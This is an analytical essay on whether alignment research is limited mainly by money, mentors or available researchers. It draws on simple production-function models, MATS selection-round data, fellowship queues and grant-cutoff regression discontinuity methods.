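# Estimating whether alignment research is constrained by money, mentors or people

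## What it means for money, mentors or people to be the constraint

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and policy, and most counts of staff and money are for that wider field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted roughly 600 full-time equivalents at technical AI safety organisations. The list includes AI companies (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind), nonprofits (31 at METR, which evaluates AI models), university groups and government bodies (50 at the UK AI Security Institute, the largest entry). These figures are rough and probably low. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10, and pointed out that many academics work on the subject without belonging to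 any safety organisation.

The companies pay for their own research. Outside them, much of the money is philanthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of that philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, names a handful of other grantmakers. Governments also contribute. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant fund to which OpenAI gave £5.6 million.

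A newcomer usually enters the field through a fellowship, a funded programme of weeks or months in which a junior researcher works under a mentor. At MATS, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship, applicants first choose broad research areas and then apply to individual mentors. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and MATS sends each successful applicant a single offer. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows then do twelve weeks of full-time research and spend at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some receive a funded extension of six to twelve months. Fellows then look for jobs. Anthropic, whose own fellowship lasts four months, reports that more than 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company.

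### Three hypotheses

People who fund and run these programmes disagree about what the programmes most lack. One answer is money. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and announced a first 60 grantees. If money is the constraint, most of the other 41 proposals were good research that nobody funded. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar programme is unlikely to run in 2026, so their next chance may be far off. But the numbers are equally consistent with reviewers having looked closely at 101 proposals and found about 60 worth funding.

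A second answer is that mentors are the constraint. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025 and concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise. Even with funding, each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the training gets worse.

The third answer is people. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) opens by stating flatly that the bottleneck is access to technical talent, and looks for more talent among the staff of IT consulting firms.

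Each hypothesis makes a different prediction about what an addition would do.

| If the field is short of | An extra $10 million | Ten extra mentors | 100 extra qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More researchers at work within months | Mentors without funds for fellows | A longer queue |
| Mentors | Unspent grants, or higher pay for senior staff | About 40 more fellows, at four each | The same number of fellows, slightly better chosen |
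| People | Higher pay for the same researchers | Empty places | Up to 100 more researchers |

In practice, a shortage of mentors is hard to tell apart from a shortage of people. Teichman's interviewees described organisations that cannot spare anyone to train juniors and therefore hire only people who need almost no supervision. Their vacancies stay open and their managers complain about the applicants, as they would if people were scarce. But a hundred more bright graduates would not fill the posts, because the organisations lack mentors to train them.

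Some of these claims may also reflect their sources' interests. MATS exists to supply mentorship, and the case for consulting firms comes from a paper that proposes recruiting from them. Both claims could still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence beyond what practitioners report.

### Four terms, and why money is different

*Research output* means the useful results a field produces. Nobody can observe it directly, so every study uses a stand-in such as papers, citations, expert ratings or adoption by developers. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with other inputs held fixed. The *binding constraint* is the input for which an extra dollar would currently raise output most. In the extreme case, it is the only input whose increase would raise output at all. The *shadow price* of a scarce input is the value of one more unit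 of it, whether or not anyone pays that price.

Pay can differ greatly from shadow price. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls interviews in which many biomedical researchers said that their best colleagues often produce far more than the rest. He adds that labs effectively have to pay them all the same. One more of these top researchers is then worth much more to a lab than the salary suggests.

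80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, did much to start this debate. Its *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) urged people who wanted to do good to worry less about raising money and more about acquiring scarce skills. Its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) withdrew much of that language. It argued that fields lack particular skills and hardly ever lack "talent" in general. Constraints come in degrees. An organisation can be short of both money and a certain kind of hire, or it can have enough of both but lack management capacity or a clear plan.

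Money contributes to research by paying for the other two inputs, mentors and people. A field is short of money when good mentors and researchers are available but nobody has funded them, and short of people when extra money would mostly raise the pay of those already there. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two hypothetical organisations with ten staff each. The one short of people has $5 million a year and has tried for twelve months to hire, but has found nobody suitable. The one short of money has under $1 million, which just covers its costs, and has turned away several suitable people.

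The first organisation might be paying too little. Vipul Naik suggested this in a 2014 essay, which *Talent vs. funding constraints* summarises, though he allowed for considerations on the other side. One of these is a calculation by 80,000 Hours. Suppose an employer with ten equally paid staff has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and in fairness raises everyone else's pay to match. The ten raises add up to one old salary, so the new person costs about twice the old salary. An employer can refuse to hire on those terms and still be short of people.

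### An invented field with fixed proportions

Suppose a field has a budget of $30 million a year and a researcher costs $150,000 a year, so the money pays for 200. It has 40 mentors with four places each, enough to train 160. A thousand applicants qualify. Nobody can do useful work without a salary and a supervisor. Counting output in supervised researcher-years,

Y = min(B / c, 4M, N)

where Y is output, B the budget, c the cost of one researcher for a year, M the number of mentors and N the number of qualified applicants. The function min picks the smallest of the three quantities, here 200, 160 and 1,000. Output is 160, and $6 million lies idle.

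An extra $10 million would raise the number of researcher-years the budget can fund to 266, but it wouldn't increase output, and neither would another 100 applicants. Each additional mentor would add four researcher-years until the fiftieth, which would bring output to 200 and exhaust the budget, so a fifty-first would add nothing. At exactly 50 mentors, there is no single constraint, because neither a mentor nor money helps alone, but a mentor together with $600,000 adds four more researcher-years.

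This version leaves out the important possibility that the idle $6 million might hire more mentors. Suppose the original 40 mentors are paid from elsewhere, and more are available at $250,000 a year. A new mentor with four researchers then costs $850,000. The idle money pays for seven such groups, output rises to 188 researcher-years, and the field is short of money again. Now the extra $10 million pays for eleven more groups and adds 44 researcher-years. If nobody can hire mentors at that price, the same donation adds nothing.

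In the same model, people are the constraint if the field has 50 mentors but only 160 qualified applicants. Employers with $30 million to spend can then bid pay up to $187,500 per person without gaining any researcher-years. In a real field, higher pay would draw some people in. How many depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by one per cent.

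### Compute and grantmakers' time

Two more inputs belong in the model. The first is compute, the processing time on specialised chips that experiments on AI models use. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, to fellows in technical subjects, a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month. Anyone who drew both in full for a year would cost $268,800, before housing or supervision. If each researcher in the invented field cost that much instead of $150,000, the budget would pay for 111 researchers, fewer than the 160 the mentors could take. So a rise in the price of compute alone could turn a shortage of mentors into a shortage of money.

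Some of what alignment researchers need isn't for sale. OpenAI noted when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project that some alignment work depends on access to frontier models and large amounts of compute, which independent researchers often lack. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models. These credits relieve a shortage of compute but do little for a researcher who needs a salary.

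The other missing input is the time of grantmakers, who find, assess and approve grants for a funder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager at Coefficient Giving estimated that a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that recruit, the money would usually go unspent for another year. On these figures, the invented field needs just one grantmaker, but it can't distribute any of its budget if that person leaves.

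A commenter on the post, who sometimes makes grants for another fund, objected sharply, naming five organisations that could each absorb an extra $10 million and asking why anyone needed more staff to see it. The manager replied that some groups may want to diversify their funders, some may be able to use more money but with a return below Coefficient Giving's bar, and others may have received a grant recently or be waiting in a queue that nobody has time to clear. Only the queue, and perhaps the lack of time to revisit recent grantees, reflects a shortage of grantmakers. A return below the bar is a judgement about the value of the work. An organisation's unmet budget is therefore weak evidence of what the field lacks until someone finds out why it is unmet. The exchange also suggests that funders can partly make up for a shortage of grantmakers' time by investigating less.

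### When one input can stand in for another

Fixed proportions are too rigid for research. A mentor can take a fifth fellow and give each a little less attention, and an experienced researcher can do without one. Economists often describe such cases with the Cobb–Douglas form:

Y = A · R^a · M^(1−a)

Here *R* is the number of junior researchers, *M* is the number of mentors, and *A* is a constant for the field's overall productivity. The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1. Having 1% more junior researchers raises output by about *a*%, and having 1% more mentors raises it by about (1 − *a*)%.

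If a = 0.5 and A = 2, 160 juniors and 40 mentors again produce 160 units of output. Adding either ten mentors or forty juniors raises output to about 179, but the mentors cost $2.5 million ($250,000 each) and the juniors cost $6 million ($150,000 each). A million dollars therefore buys 7.6 units of output through mentors and 3.1 through juniors. Mentors are the binding constraint by the definition above, though paying for more juniors still raises output. At the starting point, one more mentor adds as much output as four more juniors, so the shadow price of a mentor is $600,000. A funder should be willing to pay up to that amount for a mentor whose salary is $250,000.

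The Cobb–Douglas form assumes one particular degree of substitution. A more general one, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), leaves that degree open:

Y = 160 · [a(R/160)^ρ + (1−a)(M/40)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution: the percentage by which a cost-minimising employer changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The exponent ρ is only a convenient way to write it. As σ approaches 0 the formula becomes the fixed-proportions case, and as it approaches 1 it becomes Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, each input replaces the other more and more easily. Dividing by 160 and 40 makes every version start from the same point. With 40 mentors throughout and a = 0.5, output comes to:

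| Elasticity σ | 160 juniors | 320 juniors | 1,600 juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 213 | 291 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 160 | 226 | 506 |
| 2 | 160 | 233 | 693 |

In each of the last three rows, one per cent more juniors yields about half a per cent more output. The rows differ much only when the change is large. With σ at 0.5 and 40 mentors, output can never exceed 320, however many juniors are added. A study can therefore measure the effect of one more grant very well and still give almost no evidence about the effect of a tenfold budget.

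Estimating σ is hard even with better data than alignment has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for compute and staff at four AI companies, using 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, where the slope on logarithmic scales is σ. They got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a company's largest models it could support, σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which means fixed proportions. Both estimates assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which Whitfill and Wu admit is coarse. Still, the result reversed because they redefined one input. A study of alignment would face the same choice with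 mentors, which it could measure by the number of senior researchers or by the hours those researchers can spare.

### If funders are any good, why is there a constraint at all?

A sensible funder who learns that a million dollars buys 7.6 units of output when spent on mentors and 3.1 when spent on juniors will shift money towards mentors. Each further mentor then adds less and each remaining junior adds more, until the last dollar buys the same output either way. In the Cobb–Douglas example, the field spends $34 million, $24 million of it on juniors. Splitting the total evenly would pay for 68 mentors and 113 juniors and raise output from 160 to about 175, and neither input would then be the constraint. Some argue that if alignment's funders are competent, they made this shift long ago, so any bottleneck reported now reflects at most a small difference in returns.

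Economic models often assume that buyers already divide their spending between inputs in the best proportions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas form for research effort and suggests estimating the exponent on cognitive labour from labour's share of the economy, which works only if that assumption holds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a single profit-maximising developer allocates labour and compute, so both go wherever they maximise research output.

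Even if the objection is right, money can still be the constraint. When the last dollar buys the same output whichever input it is spent on, that common return is the shadow price of money. If it is high compared with what the same dollar would achieve in other causes, the field is short of money.

But alignment has no single developer in charge, and there are good reasons to expect the returns to money, mentors and people to stay unequal. The simplest is that training people takes years, much longer than the months needed to make a grant. According to 80,000 Hours, large funders entered its priority areas from 2014 onwards and created a sudden demand for certain skills that exceeded the supply, and the gap remained four years later. A funder can therefore see that mentors are worth more than their pay and still be unable to hire them this year.

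Organisations also can't expand in small steps. They have to hire whole people, and recruiting takes so much time and carries so much risk that an organisation may value its latest hire very highly and still not look for another. Starting a new organisation is an even larger step, because it needs both a founder and money before it can produce anything. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which was online in September 2026, is a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. It suggests that founders may be scarce, since a funder with plenty to choose from would have less need to advertise for them.

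Funding is also concentrated. Where one organisation supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, returns are equal only in that organisation's judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient Giving does not fund some entire categories of projects because of constraints on its own position, so good work in those categories can go without money while other areas have enough. Single grants can also be very large. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that most of the main donors' fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies, so they may rise and fall together. Budgets could double or halve within a year while the number of mentors hardly changed.

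These replies make persistent gaps plausible, but they don't establish which input has the highest return now. The field changes so fast that the answer from two years ago may be wrong today.

### What would have happened otherwise

The marginal product of a grant or a fellowship place is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The second outcome, the counterfactual, can't be observed. The share of Anthropic's fellows who later joined the company shows where they went, but measuring what the fellowship added would require knowing how many of them would have gone into alignment research anyway.

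Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them take alignment jobs. If 60 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme accounts for the other 20. If employers had a fixed number of posts, those 20 took jobs that 20 other people would have had. This displacement leaves the field no larger, although its members may be better chosen.

How much displacement to expect depends on which hypothesis is true. If mentors are the constraint, the next person on the list takes the place of a fellow who drops out, and the field loses only the difference in quality between the two. If people are the constraint, the place stays empty and the field loses a whole researcher. The manager at Coefficient Giving made the second kind of claim about grantmakers, saying that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is usually one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one.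 Testing this would require comparing what happened to planned grants in rounds where candidates declined with what happened in rounds where they accepted.

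## What vacancies, queues and surveys show about alignment

The easiest way to check for a binding constraint is to look for its symptoms. Development economists have long faced a similar problem, because a poor country usually lacks many things at once and its government can fix only a few. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed finding the shortage that holds growth back most, partly by looking at what people will pay to relieve it.

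A comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why counting a country's resources isn't enough to identify what limits its growth. Both countries saved little, and workers in both had few years of schooling. But borrowing was expensive in Brazil. In 1998 its real overnight interest rate was above 30%, and its foreign debt had reached 460% of exports. Its economy grew whenever foreign lenders became more willing to lend. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating and the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending abroad because they lacked borrowers at home. When Salvadoran emigrants sent more money back, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment hardly moved. An extra year of schooling raised pay a lot in Brazil but rather little in El Salvador. So more saving or schooling would probably have done little for El Salvador's growth, even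 though it had little of either.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out how to diagnose what constrains growth, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts the method to skills. The method uses four signs that an input is the constraint: its price is high, output rises when more of it becomes available, organisations go out of their way to get around the shortage, and activities that need little of it do better than those that need a lot.

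### Why the price is hard to read

Economists usually estimate the price of skills by comparing the logarithm of workers' pay with their years of schooling and experience. An extra year of schooling typically goes with 5% to 8% more pay, and a much higher figure suggests that educated workers are scarce. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the national average. Yet Santos and Hani report that they earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere with the same schooling and experience, so employers in Chiapas weren't bidding for educated people. Differences in school quality explained little of the gap.

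The same comparison for alignment would look at how pay changes with years of research experience. If it rose steeply, that would suggest senior people are scarce. But AI companies also want many of these people for work unrelated to alignment, so their pay partly reflects an industry-wide shortage. Mentors don't usually charge fellows for their time, and grant applicants don't compete by offering interest, so the remaining evidence of shortages has to come from signs other than price.

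| Scarce input | Symptom | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Good proposals go unfunded | Funders set a higher bar than reviewers, or have no time to process grants |
| Mentors | Programmes refuse qualified applicants because nobody can supervise them | The applicants are weaker than their records suggest |
| People | Funded places or posts stay empty after a serious search | Pay is too low, or nobody has time to train the available candidates |

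Alignment has both well-paid vacancies and many rejected applicants. Santos and Hani discuss a similar case, in which graduates earn a high wage premium but many are unemployed. They suggest that either the graduates' skills are poor or something keeps capable people out of the jobs that need them. In alignment, the first explanation would mean that suitable people are scarce. Under the second, a lack of supervision could be what keeps capable people out.

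### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence for a shortage of supervisors comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most interviewees were founders, hiring managers or leaders of teams and programmes. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees named supervision as the main problem. Few of the interviews concerned governance, so the conclusion applies mainly to technical research.

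The employers' hiring habits are more informative than their general complaints. They trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than publications or interviews. Some wanted longer trials, because three months often doesn't show who can work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates. Both requests suggest that employers are partly short of information, and that good candidates may already be among the applicants. Separately, internal headcount limits stopped a few larger organisations from growing, though they had the capacity.

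When an employer calls an applicant "not good enough", this may mean "too costly to train". Suppose a researcher's work is worth *v* a year to an employer who pays *w*, and the researcher needs *h* hours of a senior colleague's time. If an hour of that time has a shadow price of λ, hiring makes sense only when

v > w + hλ

An employer is considering two applicants, each of whom would be paid $150,000. The first would produce work worth $300,000 but need 200 hours of supervision, and is worth hiring if an hour of a senior person's time is worth less than $750. The second would produce only $200,000 of work but need just 20 hours, and is worth hiring if that hour is worth less than $2,500. At $1,000 an hour, the employer should hire the second applicant, who is less productive. The employer could then truthfully tell an interviewer that the first applicant didn't meet the bar, even though the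 reason was the amount of supervision they needed.

If mentors are scarce, employers should pass over able people who need guidance in favour of less able people who don't. The MATS interviewees did describe selecting for independence, which fits this prediction. But the most independent researchers are often also the best, so a shortage of excellent researchers alone would lead to much the same hiring. A better test would be to give several organisations a free outside supervisor and see whether they then hired people they had rejected.

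MATS has an interest in the answer. In its report, it thanks three funders, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and asks for donations to its next programmes. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked them, but that they seemed right in direction. None of this makes a shortage of supervisors unlikely, but 23 unquantified conversations are not enough evidence for planning a field's spending.

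### How long is the queue really?

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek reviewed roughly three years of published writing on hiring in the field. She also drew on her own research, which was not yet published, to report that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026.

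An acceptance rate of 3% makes demand look higher than it is, because it counts applications and people send several. If 2,250 places had a uniform acceptance rate of 3%, there would be 75,000 applications. If each applicant sent ten, there would be only 7,500 applicants, and 30% of them could get a place somewhere. Ten is only an illustration, because nobody has published the true average. Further applications take little work once the first is done. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on MATS's process and recommends polishing its general application, because most other fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused.

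About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier round, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Some fellows also move on to another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 between GovAI and ERA, two governance programmes. The number of newcomers is therefore somewhat lower than the total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows.

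MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications in summer 2026, up from 1,184 four rounds earlier, with a dip to 878 in between. Duplicates don't explain the rise, since only seven people appear twice in the summer 2026 count.

### Inside one selection round

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) describes that summer's applicant queue in unusual detail. About 100 mentors took part, in research groups that MATS calls streams.

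| Stage | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 |
| Received a test, an interview or other serious attention from a stream | 519 |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

The largest cut removed 1,187 people before mentors had reviewed anyone. A language model graded applications against a rubric, and MATS used the scores to shrink the pool to a size the mentors could handle. So most rejections don't show whether a mentor would have wanted the applicant. They do suggest that mentors didn't have time to read every application, which is a milder shortage than having no time to supervise.

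At MATS, 63 people made a mentor's list but were waitlisted instead of getting an offer. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) explains that the size of the cohort limits the offers but not the rankings. This is evidence against a shortage of people at MATS, because mentors named half as many again as the programme made offers to. But mentors may list reserves, so a mentor with one place could name three candidates and want to supervise only one. It's also unclear whether money or supervision determined the cohort's size.

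In an earlier round, MATS chose mentors for a programme of 80 fellows and set the minimum mentor rating partly according to how many fellows it wanted. The planned cohort size therefore partly determined the number of mentors. This hints that there was no strict shortage of mentors, which would have limited the cohort size instead. MATS could perhaps have had more mentors by accepting a lower rating. Some of the mentors it chose then took fewer fellows than it offered them.

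To test how well its screening score identifies good applicants, MATS compared it with a work test designed by Anthropic. Among 87 applicants who took the test, the correlation was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants had already passed a selection based largely on the score, so they differed less than the full pool did, and the correlation would be low even for a fairly good score. The same analysis followed 14 people who had failed the central screen but had trained with one mentor, Neel Nanda. Streams ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's own separate process. That could mean the screen misses good people, or that mentors favour those they have already trained.

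Streams also ranked a higher share of returning applicants (15.2%) than of first-time applicants (6.2%). Perhaps the returning applicants had improved in the meantime, or perhaps only those who had narrowly missed out applied again. Either way, mentors later found a fair number of previously rejected applicants acceptable, so a rejection is poor evidence that someone can't do the work.

### Why would a full queue leave empty places?

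The unfilled places Zurek found could mean that strong applicants are scarce, since the programmes had funding and thousands of people applied. She tentatively gives this explanation for governance fellowships, a few of which may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements.

A shortage of mentors would leave the same gap. A mentor might agree to take up to three fellows, then get one excellent applicant and two promising ones who would each need four hours a week. If the mentor takes only the excellent one, the programme's records will show two unfilled places and two applicants below the bar, even though the mentor would have taken both with eight more free hours a week. A programme's stated capacity is often the largest number of fellows its mentors might accept, and whether they accept that many depends on who applies.

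Overlapping applications could also leave places empty. If ten programmes make offers to the same strong candidates, the candidates will decline most of them, and some programmes may find out too late to fill the places from a waiting list. To separate these explanations, programmes would need to record whether each place stayed empty because no applicant met the standard, the mentor wanted fewer fellows, or a candidate went elsewhere. When no applicant met the standard, they could also ask whether the mentor would have accepted the next person if somebody else did half the supervision.

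An empty funded place is evidence only against a shortage of money at that programme in that round. It can't show that money is plentiful elsewhere, for example for independent researchers or new organisations.

### What organisations do to get around a shortage

People who are short of something tend to find a substitute or make it themselves. MATS (2026) added an autumn round, moving to three fellowships a year, and said it aimed to expand capacity. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pairs outside researchers with its own mentors.

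OpenAI's programme is consistent with a shortage of experienced researchers, since an employer that could easily hire them would have less reason to train new ones. The programme also takes up senior staff's time, which the company would presumably protect if supervision were desperately scarce. But a fellowship is also a five-month job trial, and employers told MATS that they wanted longer trials, so the programme may exist as much to find good researchers as to train them.

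MATS raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 for autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027. It had about 17 applicants for every offer in the summer, so it could surely have filled its places at the old rate. A likely reason is competition for the few applicants whom every programme wants, though the rise may just reflect living costs. Either way, money doesn't seem to be MATS's tightest limit.

### Asking leaders to name a price

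In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked about the shadow price directly in surveys of leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It asked how much donated money they would give up to avoid losing a recent hire for three years. For senior hires, the answers were often millions of dollars, far more than the salary. The surveys covered the whole movement, and alignment was only one part of it.

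Respondents could read the question in very different ways, so their answers don't show that people were worth many times their cost or that donors should have become employees. Two leaders could honestly give different answers about the same researcher, depending on whether they assume someone else would fill the post. For example, the researcher's work might be worth $1 million a year and the pay might be $150,000. If the post stays empty for three years, the employer loses $3 million of work and saves $450,000, a net loss of $2.55 million. If the employer instead finds a replacement after six months, at the same pay, whose work is worth $800,000 a year, that person contributes $1.625 million after pay over the remaining two and a half years, and the net loss falls to $925,000.

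Neither number measures the value of another qualified applicant. If the organisation has one post and two nearly equal candidates, a third adds almost nothing, however valuable the person in the post is. The answers also include what the employer has already spent on finding and training the hire, and would have to spend again on a newcomer. A leader also loses nothing by naming a large sum, and a high figure makes the organisation's staff sound impressive.

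The amount an organisation says it would give up for a person also depends on how much it values money. The answer is roughly the shadow price of the person divided by the shadow price of a donated dollar. An organisation with large reserves might give up $2 million for someone, while the same organisation with three months of funding left might give up $200,000. A very high answer can therefore mean that money is plentiful, even if good staff are no scarcer than before. The ratio is still useful to a funder, but only if it is reported with the date and the organisation's bank balance.

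Zurek reports that in a later survey, at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, leaders expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. That result also covers the whole movement, and she questions how well it applies to AI safety.

### From talent to money and back

Opinion about what limits alignment research has followed donors' wealth fairly closely. 80,000 Hours told people in 2015 to worry about talent gaps, and by 2018 it preferred to name the particular skills that were scarce. In 2021 Benjamin Todd argued that the money committed to effective altruism had been growing faster than the number of people who could use it well. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away at least $100 million that year. At the time, many people in the field thought the funding problem was nearly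 solved.

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the fund's promised grants were in doubt, and projects that had planned around them looked for other donors. Within months people were again talking about a funding shortage, although the field had about as many capable researchers and mentors as before. By spring 2026 the concern had reversed. Zurek cited a prediction market that put the chance of Anthropic going public by the end of March 2027 at 84%, and she expected this to bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage.

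The constraint can really change when a budget collapses and the number of mentors stays the same, so these swings don't show that people were confused. But people may also have adopted whatever view fitted the latest news, and a survey taken at any one of these moments would have captured both effects. Treating statements from 2018, 2022 and 2026 as repeated measurements of one thing would be a mistake.

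The current statements are also not independent of each other. Zurek warns that nearly all her sections rely heavily on MATS and its co-leader Ryan Kidd, and that her section on grantmakers relies heavily on staff at Coefficient Giving. Her conclusion about senior researchers draws on the MATS interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm them. She also cites supporting research by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, but BlueDot too has programmes to fund. Zurek had worked in the field for only four months and asked readers to correct her.

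### Are operations staff scarcer than researchers?

The debate about mentors is based on the assumption that organisations lack research staff. Others think they lack people to run things, such as heads of operations, programme managers, recruiters and chiefs of staff. Zurek counts operations among the hardest roles to fill. She says organisations can hire outsiders for finance and legal work, but usually want someone who knows the field for programme and talent management. Programme and talent posts may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

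A head of operations who sets up recruitment and management could let an organisation add several researchers, so one vacancy may hold back many people's work. Training programmes aim mostly at researchers, so someone with ten years of management experience has few ways to acquire the background that employers ask for. People who already have that background are often junior. Research managers are also hard to find, though they needn't be outstanding researchers. They take over part of the supervision, so having more of them would also ease the shortage of mentors. In its interviews, MATS heard of growing demand for people who manage projects and help researchers work together. Its new founding and field-building track is one response.

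Salaries don't fit this view very well. Zurek says that technical posts usually pay better than operational ones, and that leading an organisation often brings no more status or reward than research. If a head of operations made several researchers' work possible, employers should be willing to pay that person more than a researcher. Employers may misjudge the value, or nonprofits may feel unable to pay a manager that much. Otherwise, organisations could reduce the shortage by offering higher pay.

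Employers could also widen the search. One commenter disputed Zurek's claim that almost nobody outside the community has experience in building a field, and pointed to the environmental, labour and health movements, which have employed organisers for decades. The Sierra Club alone has chapters in every US state. Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find because they don't share a single network or job title. If that is right, the difficulty is in finding them and teaching them about AI safety. An employer who insists on both experience and inside knowledge will keep reporting a shortage of people, even with hundreds of experienced managers in the queue.

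Her evidence on operations comes from her own five interviews, other people's unpublished data and several forum posts, so it is thinner than the evidence on researchers. But it leads to a prediction that organisations could check from their own records. If operations staff are the tighter constraint, research hiring should speed up more in the year after an organisation fills a senior operations post than at similar organisations where the post stayed vacant.

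## Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff

Organisations that fill a senior post probably differ in other ways from those that don't, as do researchers who win grants and those who don't. *The Effects of Research Grants on Scientific Productivity and Utilisation* (Lanser and van Dalen, 2013) examined 1,572 applications to STW, a Dutch foundation that funds applied research. Winners published 3.3 more papers than losers over a four-year period that began two years after the application, but they had also published 1.3 more in the four years before that. The rest of the difference could have come from the money or from STW's skill in picking good projects.

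Regression discontinuity is meant to separate the effect of a grant from the ability of the person who wins it, by comparing only the applicants who scored just above and just below a funder's cutoff. A funder that ranks proposals and pays for them in order until the budget runs out will reject someone whose score is almost the same as the last winner's. Applicants with such similar scores are probably about equally able, so a difference in what they later produce is probably due to the grant. A lottery would make the comparison cleaner, but few funders run one, while many keep scores.

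### How the method works

Suppose a fund scores proposals from 0 to 100 and this year's money runs out at 70. An economist collects the scores of both funded and rejected applicants and subtracts the cutoff from each, so that 72 becomes +2 and 69 becomes −1. The economist can then pool rounds with different cutoffs.

The economist then chooses a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff an applicant's score can be and still count. With a bandwidth of 10, the economist uses scores from 60 to 80 and fits one line to the losers' output and another to the winners'. Suppose the losers' line rises from 3 papers at a score of 60 to 4 at the cutoff, and the winners' line rises from 4.8 at the cutoff to 5.8 at a score of 80. The jump at the cutoff, 0.8 papers, is the estimated effect of a grant. Comparing the two groups' averages would give 5.3 − 3.5 = 1.8 papers, because that difference also includes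 the effect of the winners' greater ability.

Both lines can come from one regression:

Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + γD(S − c) + ε, for |S − c| ≤ h

Here *Y* is an applicant's output, *S* the score, *c* the cutoff and *h* the bandwidth. *D* is 1 for applicants at or above the cutoff and 0 for those below it, and ε is everything else that affects output. τ is the jump, and β and γ let the two lines have different slopes. In the example, α is 4, τ is 0.8, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.

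A wide bandwidth brings in applicants who are less alike and makes the estimate depend on the fitted lines having the right shape, while a narrow one leaves few applicants to compare. In *The Impact of National Research Funds* (Benavente, Crespi and colleagues, 2012), a study of Chile's national research fund, FONDECYT, the estimates varied widely with the bandwidth. One method gave an effect of 3.5 papers with all applicants, 5.6 at the bandwidth that a standard formula recommended, and 14.0 at the narrowest bandwidth tried. The last estimate had a standard error of 11.7, which makes it too imprecise to be useful.

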